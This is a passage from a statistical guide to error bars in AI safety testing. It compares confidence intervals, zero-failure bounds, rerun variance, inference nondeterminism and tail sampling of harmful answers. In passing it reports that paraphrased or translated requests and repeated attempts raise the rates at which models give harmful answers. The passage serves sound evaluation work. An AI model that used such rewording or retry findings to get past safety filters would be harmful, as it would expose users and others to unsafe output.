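The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. The theorem doesn't specify how many scores are enough. Researchers can study this with simulations, in which they know the true failure rate and can tell whether an interval contains it, unlike in tests of a real filter. They choose a true rate, generate thousands of artificial tests from it, calculate an interval for each, and find the share of intervals that contain the chosen rate. This share, called the coverage, should be about 95% for a 95% interval.

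The simplest cases don't need a simulation. One is the earlier example of a filter that fails at random on 2% of prompts. In 13% of 100-prompt tests, the filter never fails, so the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, and the interval contains only 0% and misses the true rate. In another 0.1% of tests, the filter fails eight or more times, and the whole interval lies above 2%. The coverage is therefore about 87% instead of 95%.

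### Five simulated settings

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage under more varied conditions. In each experiment they drew 100 true values at random and generated 200 datasets per value at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. This gave a total of 80,000 datasets per experiment. Repeating the experiments with new random numbers changed the coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point.

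| Setting | How the data arise | Fell short in small tests | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, independent items | True rate equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | Normal interval, bootstrap | Wilson, Bayesian |
| One system, clustered items | Each cluster has its own rate, scattered around the overall one | Normal interval, even with clustered standard errors | Bayesian model with clusters |
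| Two systems, independent results | Two true rates drawn separately | Normal interval | Bayesian; Fisher's exact test, though too cautious |
| Two systems, same items | Results usually positively correlated | Normal interval, bootstrap | Bayesian model with pairing |
| F1 score | Random mix of true and false positives and negatives | Bootstrap | Bayesian |

The F1 score in the last row, a common measure of how well a judge or filter classifies text, combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that are flagged). The CLT doesn't apply to it directly because it isn't a simple average.

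With 100 independent items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller tests. The 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, and only about two in 100 of those rates are below 2%, so filters that rarely fail barely affect it. Coverage for these filters can be much lower, as the 87% above shows.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports similar results from a separate simulation. Anglin varied the sample size from 10 to 250 and the true rate from 0.5 to 0.95, and found that the normal interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate. In one example, a classifier catches about 88% of 30 positive cases. The normal interval for its recall runs from 76% to nearly 100%, while the Wilson interval, explained below, runs from 72% to 96%. A reader who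 saw only the normal interval might trust the classifier too much.

### Why the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is popular because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. A researcher with 100 observed results draws 100 of them at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in Bowyer and colleagues' experiments), averages each new set, and uses the range containing the middle 95% of those averages as the error bar.

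Resampling can only reuse the results the test produced. If none of the 100 prompts got past the filter, no resampled set contains a failure, and the interval is again 0% to 0%, no matter how many resamples you draw.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that basic bootstrap intervals for simulated pass-or-fail scores contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. For the difference between two systems tested on the same items, the figures were 63% and 89%. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Smoothed bootstrap intervals kept their coverage on graded scores but tended to be too wide.

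As a simple repair, Anglin proposes adding one or two invented successes and the same number of invented failures before resampling. For F1, the researcher adds invented cases to all four cells of the table of true and false positives and negatives.

A bootstrap can also fail because it resamples the wrong unit. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate apps, with several runs of each task. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the runs contained the true success rate 17% of the time, compared with 95% when the bootstrap also resampled the tasks and their configurations. The bootstrap can therefore work well when it matches the structure of the data and there are enough observations to resample.

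### Three alternatives to the normal interval

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, reverses the usual calculation. Instead of computing one standard error from the observed rate, it tries every possible true rate p and keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies. Solving for the two limits gives

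(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of items and z = 1.96. The effect on the interval's centre is like adding about four invented results, half of them failures. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), so the interval never shrinks to a point.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a possible rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of one at least as low, would be below 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

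The third option, a Bayesian interval, starts from a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each true rate is before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after k failures in n items the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The interval contains the middle 95% of the posterior. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many readers wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

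| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 3 of 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% | 0.01% to 1.2% |

When the filter with a true failure rate of 2% is tested on 100 prompts, the Wilson and Beta intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson interval contains it 98% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for single systems and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide.

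That preference is less convincing when failures are very rare. If the true rate is 0.17%, a single failure in 100 prompts puts the lower limits of the Wilson and Beta intervals above that rate. Their coverage falls to 84%, while Clopper–Pearson's is 99%. These misses make the filter look worse than it is, so they are less dangerous than the normal interval's false certainty. The two-sided Beta interval also always excludes zero, even when a test finds no failures. A one-sided upper bound avoids both problems when the question is how high the failure rate could be.

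### Tests with no failures

If a filter's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 0 failures in 100 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 2.95%, and with 0 in 300 it is 0.99%. These bounds are lower than the upper limits in the table because they put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Kaur traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

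Few papers report zeros this way, though it is easy. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods, found no false detections among 20 components and gave an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. A finer breakdown into 54 units also had no false detections, which lowered the limit to 5.4%. The paper says these results do not mean that its evaluator has no false positives.

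These bounds assume that the prompts are independent, which researchers can't check from a test with no failures. They normally estimate the correlation within a group of related prompts from how failures cluster, so here they have to borrow a design effect from another test or assume one. With a design effect of 2.8, 100 prompts count as about 36 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 8%. If the prompts were ten variants each of ten templates, and all variants of a template always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 0 failures in 10 and the bound would be 26%.

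A test with no failures also gives little evidence about which of two small failure rates is the true one. A filter with a failure rate of 0.05% would pass 520 prompts without a failure 77% of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so 59% of the time. Kaur calculates that for harm rates below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers need evidence other than benchmark results with no failures. Using a more discriminating attack would help more than adding prompts.

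### Zero failures against three

Suppose one filter fails on 0 of 100 prompts and another on 3 of a separate 100. A results table would show 0% against 3%, with the zero probably in bold. Fisher's exact test takes the total of three failures as given and calculates how often chance would put all of them in the same group. For one particular filter the probability is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 0.123

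and for either filter it is twice that, so p is about 0.25. Even five failures against none gives 0.06. It takes six to get below 0.05.

The normal approximation gives smaller p-values than Fisher's test because the filter with no failures adds nothing to the standard error of the difference. It gives p = 0.08 for three failures against none and p = 0.04 for four against none, where Fisher's test gives 0.12. Using the same 100 prompts for both filters would not make the three-failure difference significant, as the exact McNemar test on three disagreements also gives p = 0.25.

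Fisher's test is conservative, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. With uniform priors, the posterior probability that the filter with no failures is better is about 94%. The p-value and the posterior probability measure different things, and both are useful here. An operator choosing between these filters, at equal cost and equal over-refusal, should take the one with no failures, but the evidence is too weak for a paper to present that filter's superiority as established.

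The Bonett–Price interval is a good alternative to the Bayesian method for comparing two systems tested on the same items. It adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items, then applies the normal formula for paired differences. If the systems disagree on three of 100 prompts, all in the same direction, the interval runs from −1.3 to +7.2 percentage points. In Arawjo's simulations, its lowest coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which also deteriorated beyond about 125 items. Bowyer and colleagues had found that only Bayesian methods worked in this setting, but the non-Bayesian methods they tested were less suited to it than the Bonett–Price interval.

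Clustered items may also have a non-Bayesian solution, though Bowyer and colleagues knew of none that was readily available. Anglin later obtained accurate intervals for texts grouped by author by adjusting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. The second adjustment widens the interval when there are few groups. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a Bayesian approach in HiBayES, a framework for small evaluations with several levels of grouping.

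### How large is large enough?

Miller recommends the normal interval for tests with "a large number of questions" and considers the bootstrap unnecessary except for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Miller's examples include HumanEval, which has 164 problems.

In that example, the choice of interval makes little difference. For a fictional model that solves 83.6% of the problems, the normal interval runs from 77.9% to 89.3% and the Wilson interval from 77.2% to 88.5%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that CLT-based intervals are usually good enough when their assumptions hold, and work well with thousands of items. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large tests, so there is little reason to risk using the normal interval. They deliberately don't name a test size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the context.

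The expected number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts to whether a safety test's error bars will hold. If a filter fails on average once in 1,000 prompts and is tested on 1,000, the minimum Miller recommends for new tests, 37% of such tests will have no failures and the normal interval will have zero width. Miller's advice is sound for measuring a capability that models show about half the time, but unsafe for the near-zero attack success rates that developers most like to report. For those rates, Bowyer and colleagues make the stronger argument.

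The main objection to the Bayesian intervals is that they depend on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues answer that they use a uniform prior so that the data, not their expectations about a model, determine the interval. Their first experiments couldn't test this fairly because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average.

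They therefore repeated the experiments with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatch made some Bayesian intervals too wide in small tests, but this faded as the number of items grew, and coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal intervals. This answers the objection for moderate rates, but none of the checks concentrated on failure rates of 1% or less, where the prior matters most. After 0 failures in 100 prompts, the uniform prior gives a one-sided upper bound of 2.9%. The Jeffreys prior, which is also standard and gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, gives 1.9%. Reports of a Bayesian bound on a rare failure should therefore name the prior.

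### Simulated tests and real ones

Coverage in a simulation depends on the data the researcher chose to simulate. Arawjo's simulated pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%, with more than half within ten points of either end. Arawjo then repeated the exercise with real results, drawing small random subsets from large benchmarks and treating the score on the full benchmark as the true score.

| Items | Normal, simulated data | Normal, real data | Wilson, simulated data | Wilson, real data |
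|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The normal interval did better on real data than on simulated data, probably because fewer of the real scores were close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval's coverage was about right on both, which supports using it as the default. The exact size of the normal interval's coverage shortfall on one kind of test doesn't carry over to another.

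Error bars can also be less reliable on real data than in a simulation. D'Oro and colleagues found that computer-use agents tend to succeed at a given task almost always or almost never, whereas success rates in Bowyer and colleagues' main experiments were evenly spread. When D'Oro and colleagues based their simulation on this pattern, normal intervals from three runs per task covered the true rate only 25% of the time, because three runs often all succeed or all fail, which gives a normal interval zero width. Wilson intervals covered the true rate about 95% of the time.

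Even Arawjo's check on real data leaves out part of the problem, because it uses random subsets of a benchmark, which are fair samples of that benchmark by design. Arawjo cautions that the full benchmark may itself be an imperfect guide to a system's underlying performance. Safety prompts are not a random sample of the attacks a deployed filter will face, so an interval with perfect coverage in every simulation can still miss the filter's failure rate in use.

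## Repeated runs of real models: where the variation comes from

The simulations in the last section used failure rates that the researchers chose. To learn how noisy real models are and where the noise comes from, researchers have to run the same models on the same items many times. The results affect how a laboratory should spend its budget, since more answers to existing prompts require only computing time, while good new prompts usually take human work.

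### Items and answers

In Miller's split, Var(x) is the variation between items and E[σ²] the average variation between answers to the same item. With n items and K answers to each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √( (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n )

More answers per item average out the luck in the second term, but only more items reduce the first.

Suppose a filter fails on 10% of attempts, with Var(x) at 0.03 and E[σ²] at 0.06. One attempt on each of 200 prompts gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Ten attempts per prompt reduce it to 1.3, and further attempts cannot bring it below 1.2. A single attempt on each of 600 prompts also gives 1.2.

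The variance of the items' average scores is an inflated estimate of Var(x), because each average of K scores still contains some luck. Subtracting an estimate of E[σ²]/K corrects for this. Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without it, the estimate for a pair of models was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

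### Wang's all-pairs comparison

A paired standard error is calculated for a pair of models, so a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show it. Wang computed it for every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all, and plotted it against the models' accuracy.

On most benchmarks the points lie close to a single curve. For two models with accuracy near p and one answer per question, the variance of the difference is about p(1 − p), so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 times as large. Readers can use this rule when a paper publishes only averages. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models that solve about 70% would need to differ by roughly four points for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

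Wang explains the pattern with a simple model. It assumes that both systems have the same probability u of solving a given question, and that u varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which places many questions near 0 or 1. The difference between the scores of two independent answers to one question then has variance 2u(1 − u), which averages to p(1 − p) over all questions. The total variance follows this prediction even though real pairs of models don't have identical strengths. One exception is multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guessing.

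In most of these paired comparisons, answer noise was larger than item noise. Pairing removes the difficulty that two systems share, but the random variation in each system's answers is independent, so their answer variances add. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the answer part. For two training runs from the same starting model, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the answer part. Averaging each question's score over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the observed difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

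Pairing and averaging therefore work best together, as in Wang's figures for HumanEval, the 164 programming problems discussed earlier:

| Analysis | SE of difference (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging alone leaves the differences in difficulty between problems, and pairing alone leaves the luck of single answers.

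The balance between answer noise and item noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The total also held steady in Miller's true/false example, and the CRUXEval result shows that this can happen with real models. Wang's finding that answer noise is larger applies mainly to temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

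### The spread between reruns

Many papers report the mean and standard deviation of several runs of a test. That standard deviation estimates √(E[σ²]/n), which omits Var(x). Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on this variation between runs.

For the 200-prompt filter test above, the standard deviation between runs would be about 1.7 points. Someone who ran the test five times and divided that by √5 would report a standard error of 0.8 points for the mean, but the correct figure for new prompts of the same kind is 1.4. The gap widens with more runs, because the reported error approaches zero while the correct one stays above 1.2. A filter that always fails on the same two prompts would have no spread between runs.

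*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests agents on 155 safety cases in 30 categories, and its developers ran the test three times. The overall attack success rate changed little, and 16 of the categories had the same number of successful attacks in all three runs, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the totals. But with 155 independent cases and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval for new cases would still extend about eight percentage points either way. The developers sensibly don't rank the categories, which contain only about five cases each.

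The total scores from a handful of reruns also give a poor estimate of answer noise. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test in which every answer was a coin toss, then estimated the variance of the score from the five totals and from the individual answers. The estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable. Anyone with the item-level scores can therefore estimate the noise much more precisely than with the usual "plus or minus" from a few totals.

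Variation across reruns is the right measure only for claims about the items in the test, such as whether an update reduced failures on a fixed list of known attacks.

### Mixed models at NIST

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which correspond to these two kinds of claim. The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), compares ways of estimating both, using simulated data and the results of 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual).

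The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. For benchmark accuracy, this makes the intervals too wide because it includes variation from the choice of questions, even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, it is valid, and running more trials per question narrows the intervals.

Keller and colleagues narrow them further with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple model of this type, the probability p of a correct answer follows

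log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where each system has its own ability and the difficulties of the questions come from a normal distribution. The analysis estimates the abilities and the spread of the difficulties together. All 22 models' answers help to establish how hard each question is, so the estimate for any one model draws on more than its own results. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave average scores similar to those from the simpler methods, with the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy.

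The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. If the difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, or one system has weaknesses that the others lack, the intervals may be too narrow. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions, and these checks can also expose flaws in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

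Mixed models can include other sources of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds terms for the prompt wording, the temperature and the language model. Messing treats items and wordings as random draws, so the conclusions extend to other items and wordings a researcher might have used. Messing treats temperature and language model as fixed effects because evaluators normally choose them on purpose.

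### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Most of this evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 settings.

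Part of that comes from changing the temperature. The next table holds the temperature fixed and counts requests whose label changed at least once over the five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

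Flip rates overstate how much an average score would move. One odd answer out of five counts as a flip, so the rate rises with the number of runs, and flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Using three labels also raises the rate. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by type of request. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of 112 requests involving copyright failed to get the same label in at least 16 of 20 answers, while all 15 requests about self-harm met that threshold.

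Some flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those requests. This happened for only one of the 643 requests to which Llama gave identical answers. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because on Llama the majority label of three answers matched the majority label of all 20 for 95% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for one answer. This is a weak basis for a safety test. The three answers come from the same 20, so agreement must reach 100% once all 20 are included. Under a majority label, a request that gets a harmful answer six times in 20 would also count as safe. The share of harmful answers on each prompt is more useful than the majority label for estimating an attack success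 rate.

### Variation at temperature zero

In theory, a model at temperature zero should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

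The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition can change with the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines used software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

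Rounding changes a word only if the two leading candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's next-token choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, all of them among the 4.3% where the top two candidates were closest. In a separate comparison of number formats, greater precision reduced the number of changed choices from 320 with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, to 45 with float16 and none with 32-bit numbers. In one set of bfloat16 tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 altered the gap between the top candidates at about half of the steps. A laboratory that checked only the longer texts could wrongly conclude that its setup was deterministic.

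Models that reason at length are more prone to this variation, since one changed word early on can change everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the 12 setups. AIME has only 30 problems, so this is about the spread expected from 30 coin tosses. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero on AIME and 0.1 points on MATH500. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit precision for single runs at temperature zero, and otherwise several runs at a normal temperature with error bars.

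Refusals seem to be steadier than long calculations. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch size at temperature zero. Automatic scoring of three small models found a changed label in 0.51% of safety tests, but manual review of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring rules had misread. In a larger, automatically scored study of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Batching appears to cause the changes. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed label with standard software and none did with software unaffected by batch size.

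Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found even less variation. They sent 370 harmful requests to two commercially served models five times each at temperature zero. The wording of DeepSeek-V3's answers differed in 98% of repeats, but no repeat from either model changed the verdict on whether the answer was unsafe.

Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature zero are hard to compare with these results because Larsen used smaller models and three labels instead of two. Larsen's judge also had randomness of its own, whereas Zhou and colleagues ran theirs at temperature zero. The low rates are probably a better guide to clear-cut harmful requests, and Larsen's rates to borderline ones such as requests for copyrighted text.

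### Tests with rarer failures

Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, and the analysis doesn't account for groups of related questions. The variance formula applies to any score, but the finding that answer noise is the larger part of the variance might not hold for safety tests, where most prompts never or almost never succeed.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench on Qwen 2.5 7B five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same, 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

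About 63% of the variance of a single score lies between prompts. This is a rough estimate, which assumes that the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution and uses their mean of 7.5% and the 771 prompts that failed at least once in five attempts. The same distribution predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 attempts, which is reasonably close to the actual number. In Wang's beta model, 50% of the variance lies between items.

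If item noise makes up 63% of the variance, answer noise would exceed it in a paired comparison only if the two systems' failure rates across prompts had a correlation above about 0.4. Two versions of the same filter would probably be that correlated, so repeated runs would help a good deal. A filter and a monitor might not be, so a laboratory comparing them should spend more of its budget on new prompts. Wang's rule for the total variance is also less reliable for such a pair, because it assumes that both systems find the same items hard.

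Low failure rates create a further problem. Broadwater and Broadwater found that Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe answers only 0.63% of the time. If two models with that failure rate were each tested on 400 prompts, Wang's rule would give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for the difference, nearly two thirds of the failure rate. The normal approximation behind the rule is also unreliable when each model is expected to fail only two or three times. Low failure rates are a problem for mixed models too. Qwen gave no unsafe answers in 150 attempts at each of 4,140 of the prompts, and a normal distribution of prompt difficulties may be a poor fit for so many prompts with failure rates near zero.

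Safety test results also vary in ways that repeating the same prompt can't reveal. Zhou and colleagues rewrote their 370 requests in four ways, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation, and sent all versions to five models. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe answer in at least one other version. The most dangerous type of rewriting differed between models, so testing one "hard" version of each request would not solve the problem.

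The judge can have a still larger effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions to a single judge model, and the measured harm rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure or meaning. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) swapped scoring methods and prompt sets among several harm benchmarks. The median standard deviation in the unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scoring method changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. A standard error calculated with one judge includes none of the variation between judges, however many prompts and runs the test contains.

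## Sampling experiments: the spread of harmful answers

Researchers can estimate a model's average harm score precisely and still not know how often it gives a seriously harmful answer. Some therefore sample hundreds or thousands of answers to each prompt and study all the scores. Much of this work concerns unlearning, because a developer who has promised to delete someone's personal data breaks that promise if the model reveals the data once in 100 answers.

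### One answer and a thousand

Tests of unlearning usually score one answer per question, generated at temperature zero (greedy decoding). In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn compared these answers with random samples at the settings people normally use. One test used a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. The greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had worked, but the sampled answers still leaked. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the expected leakage was above 10%.

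This result is not an artifact of the bound. At the paper's default settings of 1,024 answers per question and 99% confidence, the bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 of the answers leak.

The same paper used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, to compare unlearning methods. Some pairs of methods scored identically on the greedy answer but had very different score distributions across 1,024 sampled answers. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, three open models also looked safer when judged by their greedy answers than by sampled ones.

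In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled even more answers, 10,000 for each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
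| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers also affected the ranking. The 8B Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

Counts of "at least one in 10,000" are very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The real error rate was probably lower, at least for Olmo, where the judge would have been wrong about twice in 100,000 answers even if every flag had been a mistake. But a similar error rate on Phi-4 could account for much of its 27.1%, so someone should read the flagged answers before treating such figures as harm rates.

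Greedy tests do suit models that are also deployed at temperature zero, which Larsen suggests for safety-critical uses because answers vary least there.

### What a thousand answers can rule out

Scholten and colleagues propose bounds that hold for any distribution of a model's outputs. For pass-or-fail scores, they use the upper Clopper–Pearson limit described in the section on simulations. If none of 1,000 answers leaks information, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence.

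For scores between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between an answer and the deleted text, they use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of n sampled answers that score x or less. With confidence 1 − α, the true probability that the next answer scores above x is at most

1 − Fₙ(x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

for every x at once. The last term is a margin added to the observed share. At 95% confidence and n = 1,000 it is 3.9 percentage points. At the paper's own settings, 99% confidence and 1,024 answers, it is 4.7 points. Since the whole curve is bounded, the same method also gives limits on the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

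The DKW margin is equally wide everywhere, although chance variation is much smaller near 0% and 100% than in the middle. This makes it a poor tool for rare failures:

| Answers above the threshold, out of 1,000 | Upper bound, pass-or-fail method | Upper bound, DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 52.6% | 53.9% |

Reducing the DKW margin to 0.3 percentage points would take more than 160,000 answers per prompt. A researcher who can name the important thresholds in advance should convert the graded scores to pass or fail at each one. Even with ten thresholds and the 5% error risk divided equally among them, zero failures in 1,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate at each threshold. The DKW bound is more useful for drawing a whole curve, or when the researcher picks the threshold after seeing the data.

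Both bounds apply only to the next answer, and the risk grows quickly if a user can retry. Under the formula for K attempts, a failure probability of 0.3% becomes 32% over 128 independent attempts, and 3.9% becomes 99%. So 1,000 clean answers are weak evidence of what a user might extract in 128 tries.

These bounds also apply to one prompt at a time. If a laboratory calculates separate 99% bounds for 100 prompts, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 63%. The bounds also don't cover prompts the laboratory didn't test, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with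 the worst rewording.

### The most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure repeated attempts directly with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. For pass-or-fail scores, leak@k is the K-attempt formula averaged over the questions.

They draw 200 answers to each question and calculate leak@k for values of k up to 128. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate for that question is

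1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

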